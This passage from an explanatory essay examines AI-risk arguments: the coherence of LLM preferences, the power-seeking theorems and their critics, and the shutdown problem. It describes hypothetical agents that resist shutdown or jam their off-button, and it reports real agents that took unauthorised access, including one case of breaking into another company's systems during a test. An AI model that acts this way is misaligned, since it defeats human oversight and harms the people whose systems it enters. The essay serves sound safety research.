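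$$\tfrac12\ln 1.2+\tfrac12\ln 0.8\approx -0.020$$

After 100 rounds with 50 heads, the ratio is $1.2^{50}\times 0.8^{50}$, or about 0.13. Alice has roughly $23 of the $200 and Bob has the rest.

This is real selection against a false belief, but it is slow and noisy. Alice is ahead after 100 rounds if the coin lands heads 56 times or more, which happens about 14% of the time. The chance that she is ahead after 1,000 rounds is below one in a thousand. The pressure also weakens quickly as the error shrinks. If Alice had believed 55%, she would fall behind at only 0.005 a round, a quarter as fast, and would typically still have 60% as much as Bob after 100 rounds.

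Other traits can outweigh accuracy. Suppose Alice spends 1% of her wealth each round and Bob spends 4%. Her thrift now gains her more than her false belief costs her, and after 100 rounds she typically has nearly three times as much as he does. Blume and Easley proved more generally in a 2006 paper that if traders can bet on every possible event, a trader's long-run survival depends only on patience and accuracy. Among equally patient traders, those with less accurate beliefs than a rival therefore eventually lose nearly everything.

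This theorem can't show that markets turn traders into expected-utility maximisers, because it assumes that all traders already are. The 1992 paper allowed other ways of investing and found only a weak link between rationality and success. Suppose Carol knows that the coin is fair and cares only about her expected winnings. Alice's bets have made tails cheap, so Carol stakes everything on tails and is ruined the first time the coin lands heads. She is an expected-utility maximiser with true beliefs, yet her chance of lasting ten rounds is about one in a thousand. A machine that always puts half its money on each side does exactly as well as Bob, without any beliefs or goals. Selection favours whatever behaviour succeeds, and several quite different kinds of agent may produce it.

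Blume and Easley also showed that their result can fail in incomplete markets, where there are some events that nobody can bet on. Suppose two farmers can put money in a bank but can't insure their harvests or bet on them. One wrongly expects a drought, so she saves more than her neighbour. She can't lose money betting on a drought, and her extra saving makes her richer than her neighbour.

AI training is like an incomplete market, because it tests a system on some tasks and never on others. An assistant that books thousands of trips under a fixed budget may well lose any cyclic preferences among the things it buys, but training can't remove a cycle among things the assistant never has to choose between. A preferential gap may survive even in familiar situations, since a system can keep one without wasting anything. Selection is therefore much stronger evidence that AI will be good at reaching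 outcomes like those in training than that it will have complete preferences over everything.

AI Impacts lists four further conditions a system must meet to correct itself: it must be able to detect the incoherence, the likely loss must be large enough to bother with, it must see the loss as a reason to change, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Many programs fail the last condition. Not every correction helps, either. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that something is wrong with how it values oranges, so it lowers their value to match pears. It then prefers bananas to oranges and is as incoherent as before. Grace guesses that most corrections would go better.

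### Whether more capable models are more coherent

If selection or scale makes AI more coherent, tests of existing systems might show it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models choices between pairs of events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each event. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each event varies at random around an average. For any two events, let $d$ be the gap between the averages, and let $s$ (a standard deviation) measure how much the difference between the two utilities varies. The chance of choosing the event with the higher average is then

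$$\Phi(d/s)$$

The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ turns $d/s$ into a probability, which is 50% if there is no gap and approaches 100% as the gap grows.

The more capable models gave more decisive answers, and utilities explained those answers better. Cycles among three events also became rarer, making up less than 1% of cases in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from a model that answered by tossing a coin. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

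These results are strong evidence that language models don't answer such questions at random, but weaker evidence that their preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues take decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap. To find one, they would have had to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changed. The results also don't show that losses made the models coherent, since the test didn't penalize cyclic preferences. The coherence may come from the text the models learned from. The researchers suggest that learning from much the same text explains another of their findings, that the more capable models had more similar utilities.

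Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the options. They took statements from the earlier list and wrote six more versions of each, three that weakened whatever made it attractive and three that strengthened it. For example, a statement about a city cleaning up its river might range from removing some litter to making the water fit to drink. After checking the versions, they kept 100 of these ladders and compared every rung with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose the ladder's statement at least as often at each higher rung. If its choices ever become less frequent, the whole ladder fails against that comparison. Each model therefore faced 3,000 such tests, and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed them at these rates:

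| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best both times, so coherence didn't simply rise with size. Letting a model reason before answering helped every time, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it.

It is hard to say how bad these scores are. The test is strict in that one small dip in seven rungs counts as a failure, but a statement that loses at every rung passes automatically because its score never falls. Ajayi and colleagues also left out the statements about power-seeking and self-preservation because the original list already contained graded versions of them, though these statements matter most to the risk argument. Their results may be compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who compared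 models over a much wider range of ability. Coherence could rise a lot between weak models and good ones, and then depend more on other things, such as reasoning.

Newer work has asked whether models act on the preferences they state. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that the link between capability and coherence also appears in new sets of choices that reveal preferences without asking for them, though it mentions other research that found only moderate coherence in such choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that models choose consistently between outcomes. They then offered outcomes the models had said they liked as rewards for good essays, translations and other writing. For every model and task, a panel of AI judges that didn't know about the offers rated this work no higher than work done for outcomes the models disliked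 or for no reward.

These models may not want anything in the sense the risk argument requires. They may also have been writing as well as they could already, so no reward would have improved the work. Either way, the experiment shows that a consistent ranking on a questionnaire is poor evidence of a goal that drives behaviour.

A model whose own preferences are consistent may also judge its user's preferences inconsistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a person's description of what they wanted and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function came close to fitting the answers. An assistant that relied on such judgments could waste its user's money, so its makers would have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

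Hägele and colleagues measured coherence in yet another way, by looking at mistakes. Suppose one kitchen scale always reads 100 grams too high, while another reads 100 grams too high half the time and 100 grams too low the other half. The first scale's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance. For AI, a consistent error might come from steadily pursuing the wrong goal, whereas an inconsistent one doesn't serve any goal. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

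$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

The researchers usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question, from models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to the same question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

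Model size had mixed effects on coherence. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

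Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. Their measurements support this less firmly than they might seem to, because incoherence is measured as the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.03 for each. The large model's incoherence is 50%, compared with 25% for the small one, even though the large model is both less biased and less erratic. A model can also make scattered mistakes on hard science questions and still be reliably goal-directed in work it does well. Developers can also reduce variance. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that this is harder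 for an agent acting in the world, which often can't undo a step and try again.

They also point out a kind of bias that their experiments could hardly have detected. Most of their tasks had a correct answer or a clear measure of success, and they believe that training rewarded something close to what people wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting error will come to dominate, because more capable models will have less of every other kind of error. The agent that learned to drive its boat in circles for points had this fault, and further training on the same score would only have made it better at collecting points.

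## Power-seeking theorems and the older argument they formalised

Even if training produces AI systems that reliably pursue goals, the risk argument also needs the premise that power is useful for achieving many different goals. People defended this premise with informal arguments for thirteen years before Turner and his colleagues published the best-known theorem about it. Critics have since attacked both the informal arguments and the theorem.

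### The informal argument

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that we can predict some of what an intelligent agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants. A machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible has the same reason to protect itself as the one sent to fetch coffee. It also has a reason to protect its goals, because it can foresee that there will be fewer paperclips if someone makes it want as few as possible. Tarsney lists other things that people have proposed as useful for almost any goal, including resources, information, greater intelligence and open options.

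Omohundro and Bostrom say little explicitly about power, but most of the things they list are ways of having more of it. Carlsmith makes the connection directly, writing that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so an agent with problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, other things being equal.

Other things often aren't equal. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

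- Some means, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
- They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's one-sentence definition of instrumental convergence moves from the first claim to the second, but Thorstad's bank robbery example shows that the second doesn't automatically follow from the first. The risk argument requires something close to the third claim.

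Tarsney describes what people add to get there, including the claim that nobody can be very confident, before releasing an AI agent, that training has removed a tendency that most possible goals would produce. This claim rests partly on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection, so a machine that is very good at working out how to achieve its goals may have almost any final goal. It also rests on the claim that it is hard to give a machine the right goals.

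The other addition is that a superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophic for us. It might gain power and leave people with no say in their future. It might use that power to achieve a final goal that is terrible for us. Or the best way to get power might be terrible, such as killing anyone who could threaten it later. None of these additions is a theorem. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because it isn't yet clear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

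### What Turner and colleagues proved

Some researchers had replied to Omohundro and Bostrom that people who expect machines to seek power are imagining them as human. To clarify this dispute, Turner and colleagues set out to show that a tendency to seek power can come from the structure of an agent's environment, without any human-like drive to dominate.

The power-seeking theorems use a standard model called a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it takes an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. Each state gives a reward, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 fixes how much less the agent values a reward for each step it has to wait. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent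 becomes more patient, and in the limit only its long-run average reward matters.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a reward function $R$, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most discounted reward that the agent can collect if it starts in state $s$. The power of $s$ is an average over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

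Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can move to either of two other states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

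A small example shows how the main proof works. A robot can shut down permanently, or it can stay on and settle permanently in either a depot or a workshop. It maximises only its long-run average reward, and the rewards for the three end states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Reward for off | Reward for depot | Reward for workshop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
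| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six orders, for a reason that doesn't depend on the numbers. If shutting down is best in an order, swapping the rewards for being off and being in the depot gives the depot the highest reward, so staying on becomes best. In the table, this swap turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. Each order that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on. Staying on is also best in the two remaining orders, where the workshop has the highest reward.

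When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour staying on, they mean something like this. Start with any reward function, and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Then

$$\#\{\text{reassignments that favour staying on}\}\;\ge\;\#\{\text{reassignments that favour shutdown}\}$$

In Pac-Man, for example, the player can die at once or stay alive and reach thousands of other situations. If the rules of movement stay the same but the rewards vary, staying alive is best under most reward functions, in this sense of "most".

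The 2021 theorem guarantees only that, when the same rewards are reassigned among the outcomes in every possible way, the reassignments that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour avoiding it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the tendency to avoid shutdown gets stronger as the number of options grows. In an example with three places to settle, at least three-quarters of the reassignments favour avoiding shutdown. With $n$ places and rewards that all differ, shutdown is best in only one of every $n+1$ reassignments. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

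Turner and colleagues infer that agents like these would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. This conjecture is the part closest to what worried Omohundro and Bostrom.

### Where the hypotheses fail

The result about shutdown has these hypotheses:

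- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent's reward depends only on the state.
- The agent acts optimally, and cares only about its average reward in the long run.
- The agent can end up in at least one other state in which it can stay for ever, as it can when it is off.

The last condition is a special case of a more general one. The theorem can compare two sets of long-run options only if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. That is, swapping the names of some states in pairs must turn the smaller set into part of the larger one, as swapping "off" and "depot" did.

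Turner and colleagues say that agents in real tasks often observe only part of the world and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also note that their definition of power counts outcomes an agent could reach only with knowledge it lacks. For example, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second definition based on the policies an agent can find, though their main theorems concern optimal agents.

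Critics of the theorem have focused on its requirement for a copy, because it rules out many environments that look ordinary, including some with cycles. For example, a security robot that stays on might have to walk back and forth between two rooms for ever. Its long-run reward is then the average for the two rooms, and relabelling the states cannot turn being off, which is a single permanent state, into an endless walk between two. The theorem's conclusion can also fail here, because whether staying on is usually best depends on the reward values. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the off state and the two rooms in three ways. Staying on is best when being off gives 0. In the other two cases, being off gives 1 and the rooms average a half, so shutting down is best. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, staying on is best in two of the three cases.

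Randomness causes similar trouble. If one route leaves the robot in the depot 70% of the time and another leaves it there 60% of the time, renaming the states won't turn one route into the other. Turner and colleagues correctly write that their theorems apply to environments with randomness, but they concede that irregular randomness makes the condition hard to meet.

The theorem shows where optimal agents tend to end up, so it gives a reason to expect one action over another only if the choice permanently rules out some options. If a robot can walk into a corridor and back out, entering and staying out leave it with the same long-run options, and the theorem gives no reason to expect either. Turner and colleagues remark that a robot which tends not to stay in one spot forever may still pass through it. The theorem therefore applies well to shutdown if the robot can never undo it, but poorly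 to saving money or borrowing computing power, since an agent can often spend the money or return the computers.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he argues that it doesn't establish that AI will catastrophically disempower humanity. If an agent were already trying to take control, its tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why we couldn't simply turn it off, but not why it was trying to take control in the first place. In the theorem, having power just means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales would want that too.

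A defender might answer that an agent keeps its options open by taking everyone's resources, so that nobody can interfere. Thorstad replies, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that removing people might close off options, because fewer agents would be left to interact with. Even an agent that likes to keep its options open may not care about making them as secure as possible, especially if doing so would cause a catastrophe.

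Thorstad's next objection uses the theorem's own counting method against it. Suppose engineers replace the single off state with a large set of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. Thorstad calls this set Dreamland and imagines the agent counting sheep there. In the robot example, three sleep states are enough, one each for counting sheep, goats and cows for ever. With the depot and the workshop, there are now five end states. Five different rewards can be ordered in 120 ways, and a sleep state has the highest reward in 72 of them. The count now favours shutdown, although nothing outside the robot has changed.

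If the number of states predicts what agents will do, most agents would go to Dreamland, and the danger would have an easy remedy. It is more sensible to think that an intelligent agent would see that all the kinds of sleep are much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states shows little about what the agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

The Dreamland example weakens the informal argument much less. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels can't deliver any while it is off and dreaming, however many different dreams it could have. It therefore has a reason to stay on, which we can see without counting states. Omohundro and Bostrom had goals like this in mind, where being off interferes with what the agent wants.

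Thorstad's remaining objection is that reassigning rewards gives little evidence of what an actual agent wants. Staying on is best in four orders out of six. If every order were equally likely, a robot would have a two-in-three chance of wanting to stay on, but people choose the rewards and training shapes the result. Thorstad uses his own values as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most rearrangements of those values would favour a crime, but it isn't luck that his actual values don't. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage power-seeking.

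Turner has since become a harsher critic of such counts than Thorstad. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and gives his own two theorem papers as the examples. The post quotes a case from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which researchers train a neural network on some of the possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Of all the functions that get those sums right, only a tiny fraction get even half of the remaining sums right. Counting these functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learns to add.

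The most serious attempt to bring training into the theory came in 2023, when Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered an agent that has learned a goal consistent with its training rewards and then meets an unfamiliar situation where it can avoid shutdown. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent will probably avoid it. This is an improvement because training fixes the agent's values in familiar situations and leaves only the rest open. But the functions in the addition example also agree on all the training data, and counting them still gave the wrong prediction. Which goals a system carries into new situations depends on how training works, and people mostly have to learn that by experiment. In any case, Thorstad counts this result among those about avoiding shutdown rather than gaining power.

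### Thorstad on the informal argument

Thorstad does not conclude from any of this that the risk argument fails, nor would he be justified in doing so. He examines the informal argument separately, on its merits.

The version Thorstad chooses starts from the claim that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. He agrees that some misalignment is likely, but says that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. For the argument to reach disempowerment, the agents would have to give far too little weight to human control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything we might lose.

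Thorstad then considers the usual reasons for expecting this. One is that designers may reward the wrong thing. Stuart Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. Another reason is that a goal that works in training may fail elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to make such a mistake.

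This seems a good reply to stories about machines that take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do halfway through a long task, because what a model says about a plan may not match what it does. Zhou and Ackerman found, for instance, that models' stated preferences had no visible effect on how well the models worked.

Thorstad also claims that theorists turned to power-seeking theorems precisely because the informal arguments hadn't persuaded people. He cites no survey or testimony for this. The claim fits how Turner and colleagues introduced their paper, as a contribution to a dispute between people who expected machines to seek power and people who thought this was anthropomorphism. But that introduction suggests they wanted to clarify the dispute, which isn't quite the same as wanting to persuade the doubters.

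If Thorstad is right, the theorem's failure matters a great deal to readers who were persuaded only by the theorem, but very little to those who had accepted the premise since 2008 because of the paperclip maximiser thought experiment.

### What is left without the theorem

Without the theorem, the reasons that Omohundro and Bostrom gave remain. Turner had already separated these reasons from the mathematics when Rohin Shah and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a mistake in his interpretation of an earlier version of the theorem. He had taken it to show that optimal agents tend to seek power. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019), he explained that one relationship he had proved was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same quantity.

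He gave an example that Shah had suggested. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. After trade school she can still go to college, so trade school leads to all three careers and gives her more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the one she would like best, she should go straight to college two times out of three, because trade school would only delay her. So an optimal agent does not always head for the state with the most power.

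Turner withdrew the interpretation and softened the language of his earlier post, but he knew of no error in the proofs. He still thought there was a strong conceptual argument that most agents would seek power, based on noughts and crosses, where most goals give a player a reason to delay the end of the game. This position was reasonable, because the student shows that agents sometimes pass up power when it is out of their way, which is compatible with the informal argument.

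A commenter on the post proposed that gaining power is more robust to mistakes and changed circumstances than heading directly for the goal. This is another reason to value power, and it doesn't depend on any count of reward functions. For example, a traveller with exactly enough money for one train is stuck if the operator cancels it, while one with plenty of money can take a taxi or wait in a hotel. In reply to another question, Turner agreed that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead.

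Of the theorem's assumptions, optimal behaviour is the one that real systems most obviously violate. When this assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but power-seeking doesn't become less likely across the board. A fallible agent may need reserves that an all-knowing one could do without. A critic in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* similarly argues that if an AI would have bad goals when training works perfectly, we can't expect flaws in training to give it good ones.

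In that post, Turner also writes that he is not making a positive argument that alignment is easy, and he still worries about people turning AI systems into agents and setting them large projects. One reader asked about a different method, training a capable reasoning system on results for a very long time, until it learns to pursue outcomes in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner answered that this could be a very bad idea: "you train for agency, you might well get agency".

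Other writers never depended much on the theorem. Carlsmith used it as additional support for an argument he made in prose. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still give instrumental convergence as one of their reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed, along with the likelihood of conflicting goals and the uninspiring record of alignment techniques.

But the informal argument has formal critics of its own. Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" examines what follows if we assume only that an agent is rational and has random desires. According to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Gallow found that such agents tend to keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less to chance. Two of these tendencies were on the older list, but Gallow found no tendency to acquire resources or improve oneself. He thought the tendencies he did find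 gave at best weak support to the fear of catastrophe.

Thorstad concludes that we can't show that agents will seek power in a worrying way without assuming more about what they want. Some of these assumptions can come from what we know about AI companies. An agent with random desires is as likely to want few resources as many, but companies build agents to write software, sell things and run projects, and money and computers help with all of these. The same knowledge can also be reassuring, because designers may choose goals with limits, such as finishing a task within a fixed budget. So the premise that power is useful for many goals survives, but the more it relies on the goals people give AI, the more it depends on their decisions.

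Tarsney made the most careful attempt to identify what is true in the old idea. He drops the assumption that the agent collects rewards over time and lets it rank final outcomes in any way. He represents the agent's future choices and chance events as a decision tree, in which each strategy gives a lottery over the outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he considers utility functions chosen at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He finds that power, on several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal to varying degrees.

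The simplest part of this is easy to see. Let $\mathcal L(t)$ be the set of lotteries that the agent can still choose from after taking option $t$. If option $t$ leaves open everything that option $t'$ does, the agent can do at least as well with $t$, whatever its utility function $u$:

$$\mathcal L(t')\subseteq\mathcal L(t)\;\Rightarrow\;\max_{l\in\mathcal L(t)}u(l)\;\ge\;\max_{l\in\mathcal L(t')}u(l)$$

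But many choices aren't like this. A young woman who trains as a surgeon can do things that she couldn't do if she went to sea, and vice versa, so which option gives her more power depends on what she wants. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations knowing that power is generally useful doesn't help predict what an agent will do. He argues that the prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could do everything that the surgeon and the sailor can, so the comparison would no longer depend on its goals.

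Tarsney's theorems rely on the familiar assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. He calls this assumption substantive and is sceptical of the coherence arguments for it. If advanced AI doesn't maximise expected utility, his theorems don't apply to it either. The simple point about extra options probably still holds, since almost any agent that chooses sensibly by its own standards can ignore the options it doesn't want. But that point gives an agent a reason to prefer having power only when it can have it without giving up anything else it cares about.

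Some evidence now comes from AI agents themselves. In 2025 and 2026, companies and outside researchers described agents that, to help with a task, took access or resources nobody had given them. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. Such cases are good evidence that current agents can treat unauthorised access as a means to an end, and that some do so without being asked. They don't show how common this is across tasks and models, or that the agents value power beyond the task or would seek lasting control over people. Nor has anyone seen how an agent behaves when it has a real chance of near-absolute power, the situation where Tarsney expects instrumental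 convergence to predict the most.

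## The shutdown problem, where the argument did depend on a theorem

A natural reply to the concern that AI systems may come to seek power is that people can switch them off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that shutdown entered arguments about existential risk as an answer to this reply, because it is surprisingly hard to design a useful agent that has no reason to resist shutdown.

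In Thornley's formulation, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that:

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button
- otherwise pursues its goals competently

A program that does nothing meets the first two conditions, so the difficulty is meeting all three at once. The agent must not try to cause its own shutdown because an agent that wanted to stop might do something alarming to make people press the button.

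### The search for a utility function

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They studied the shutdown button as a small model of this problem. They assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, and so has complete preferences, and looked for a utility function that would make it behave well.

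The obvious approach, giving the agent one set of utilities for when nobody presses the button and another for when somebody does, can give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose a warehouse robot gets 10 for carrying on with its work and 4 for shutting down when someone presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Jamming the button takes a little effort but guarantees 9, so the robot jams it. If shutting down is worth 16 instead, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 13, while making sure that someone presses it gives 16.

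If shutting down is worth about 10, interfering isn't worth the effort. But the easier it is to interfere, the closer the value of shutting down has to be to 10, so a small change can matter. For example, if the robot finds a better way to do its work, carrying on becomes worth more than 10, and it again has a reason to jam the button.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a technique, due to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that keeps the two sides equal. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work and $U_S$ the one for shutting down, and let $a$ be what the agent does before anyone decides whether to press the button. If someone presses it, the agent gets $U_S$ plus a correction:

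$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{pressed};a]$$

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down when someone presses it, but until then it acts as if it were certain that nobody will, and this has two bad effects.

One is that the agent won't make any effort to keep other machines under control. If it writes the software for diggers on a building site, it won't accept a slight inconvenience to make the diggers stop when someone presses the button. The other is that it tries to manage the news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent values this plan at 10, so it builds the arm.

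Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution yet. They didn't claim that the problem was unsolvable, and they suggested that a solution might mean "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely".

Yudkowsky, one of the paper's authors, later took a stronger view. Thornley, commenting as EJT, points out that Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect disaster from AI, describes corrigibility as "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning" and cites the failed search of 2015. Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions for their results, so on this view a willingness to be switched off conflicts with pursuing goals at all.

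### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proved three theorems that help to explain why the search failed. One is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. The theorem has these hypotheses:

- The agent's preferences are transitive, and its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers, and doesn't mind shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between.
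- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care about interfering with the button as such, only about what happens as a result.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

This theorem doesn't assume completeness, and it leaves open whether the agent has either preference. Thornley's next theorem shows that an agent will usually have one of them if its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what else is available. If such an agent has no preference between two outcomes but prefers a third to one of them, it must also prefer the third to the other.

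A run is everything an agent does until it shuts down. An agent with complete preferences might value a short run and a long run at 10 each, so it doesn't care which it gets. If someone then gives it a better task for the later hours, the long run becomes worth 11. The agent prefers the new long run to the old one, so it must also prefer it to the short run. It now has a reason to resist shutdown. If the short run had improved instead, the agent would have had a reason to seek shutdown.

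An agent with a preferential gap between short and long runs can also prefer the new long run to the old one. But it still has no preference between the short run and either long run, so it has no reason to interfere with the button.

With complete preferences, exact ties are rare. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. If it prefers more facts to fewer within each length, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so it cares when it shuts down in at least 30.

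The remaining theorem, which also assumes completeness, is about how much an agent will sacrifice to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent would give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. Suppose too that, once it has discovered 50 facts today, it doesn't care whether it shuts down tonight or spends tomorrow discovering nothing. Then it would rather discover nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than discover 50 today and shut down tonight. It will therefore sacrifice today's 50 facts if it must to keep running. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and an agent needs patience to be useful.

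Together the theorems seemed to show that a useful agent must often care when it shuts down. That conclusion did depend on the theorems, and specifically on their assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. The main reason to expect completeness was the coherence argument, but capable agents can have incomplete preferences without wasting anything.

EJT also thinks Soares and colleagues considered only complete preferences because they believed coherence arguments required them. Their paper doesn't defend the assumption, so this is a plausible guess.

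### Training an agent not to mind when it stops

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, an agent that manages someone's savings would prefer finishing on Friday with $1,100 to finishing on Friday with $1,000, but would have no preference between either of these and finishing on Tuesday with $500. A lack of preference between two options usually ends if one of them improves enough, but this one has to persist no matter how much either option improves.

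Here "preference" describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. This is worrying, because an agent that decided at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous.

Thornley's answer relies on the fact that real agents usually choose between actions that leave several run lengths possible, rather than choosing an exact length. He proved that, under some further conditions, an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length will be neutral, meaning that it will never give up anything to make one length more likely than another.

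Suppose an agent is writing a speech for a mayor and can spend some of its time on changing when it is likely to shut down:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the timing | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will change the timing. A neutral agent will not, because it compares 4 with 3 and 9 with 8 and finds that the change makes the speech worse in both cases.

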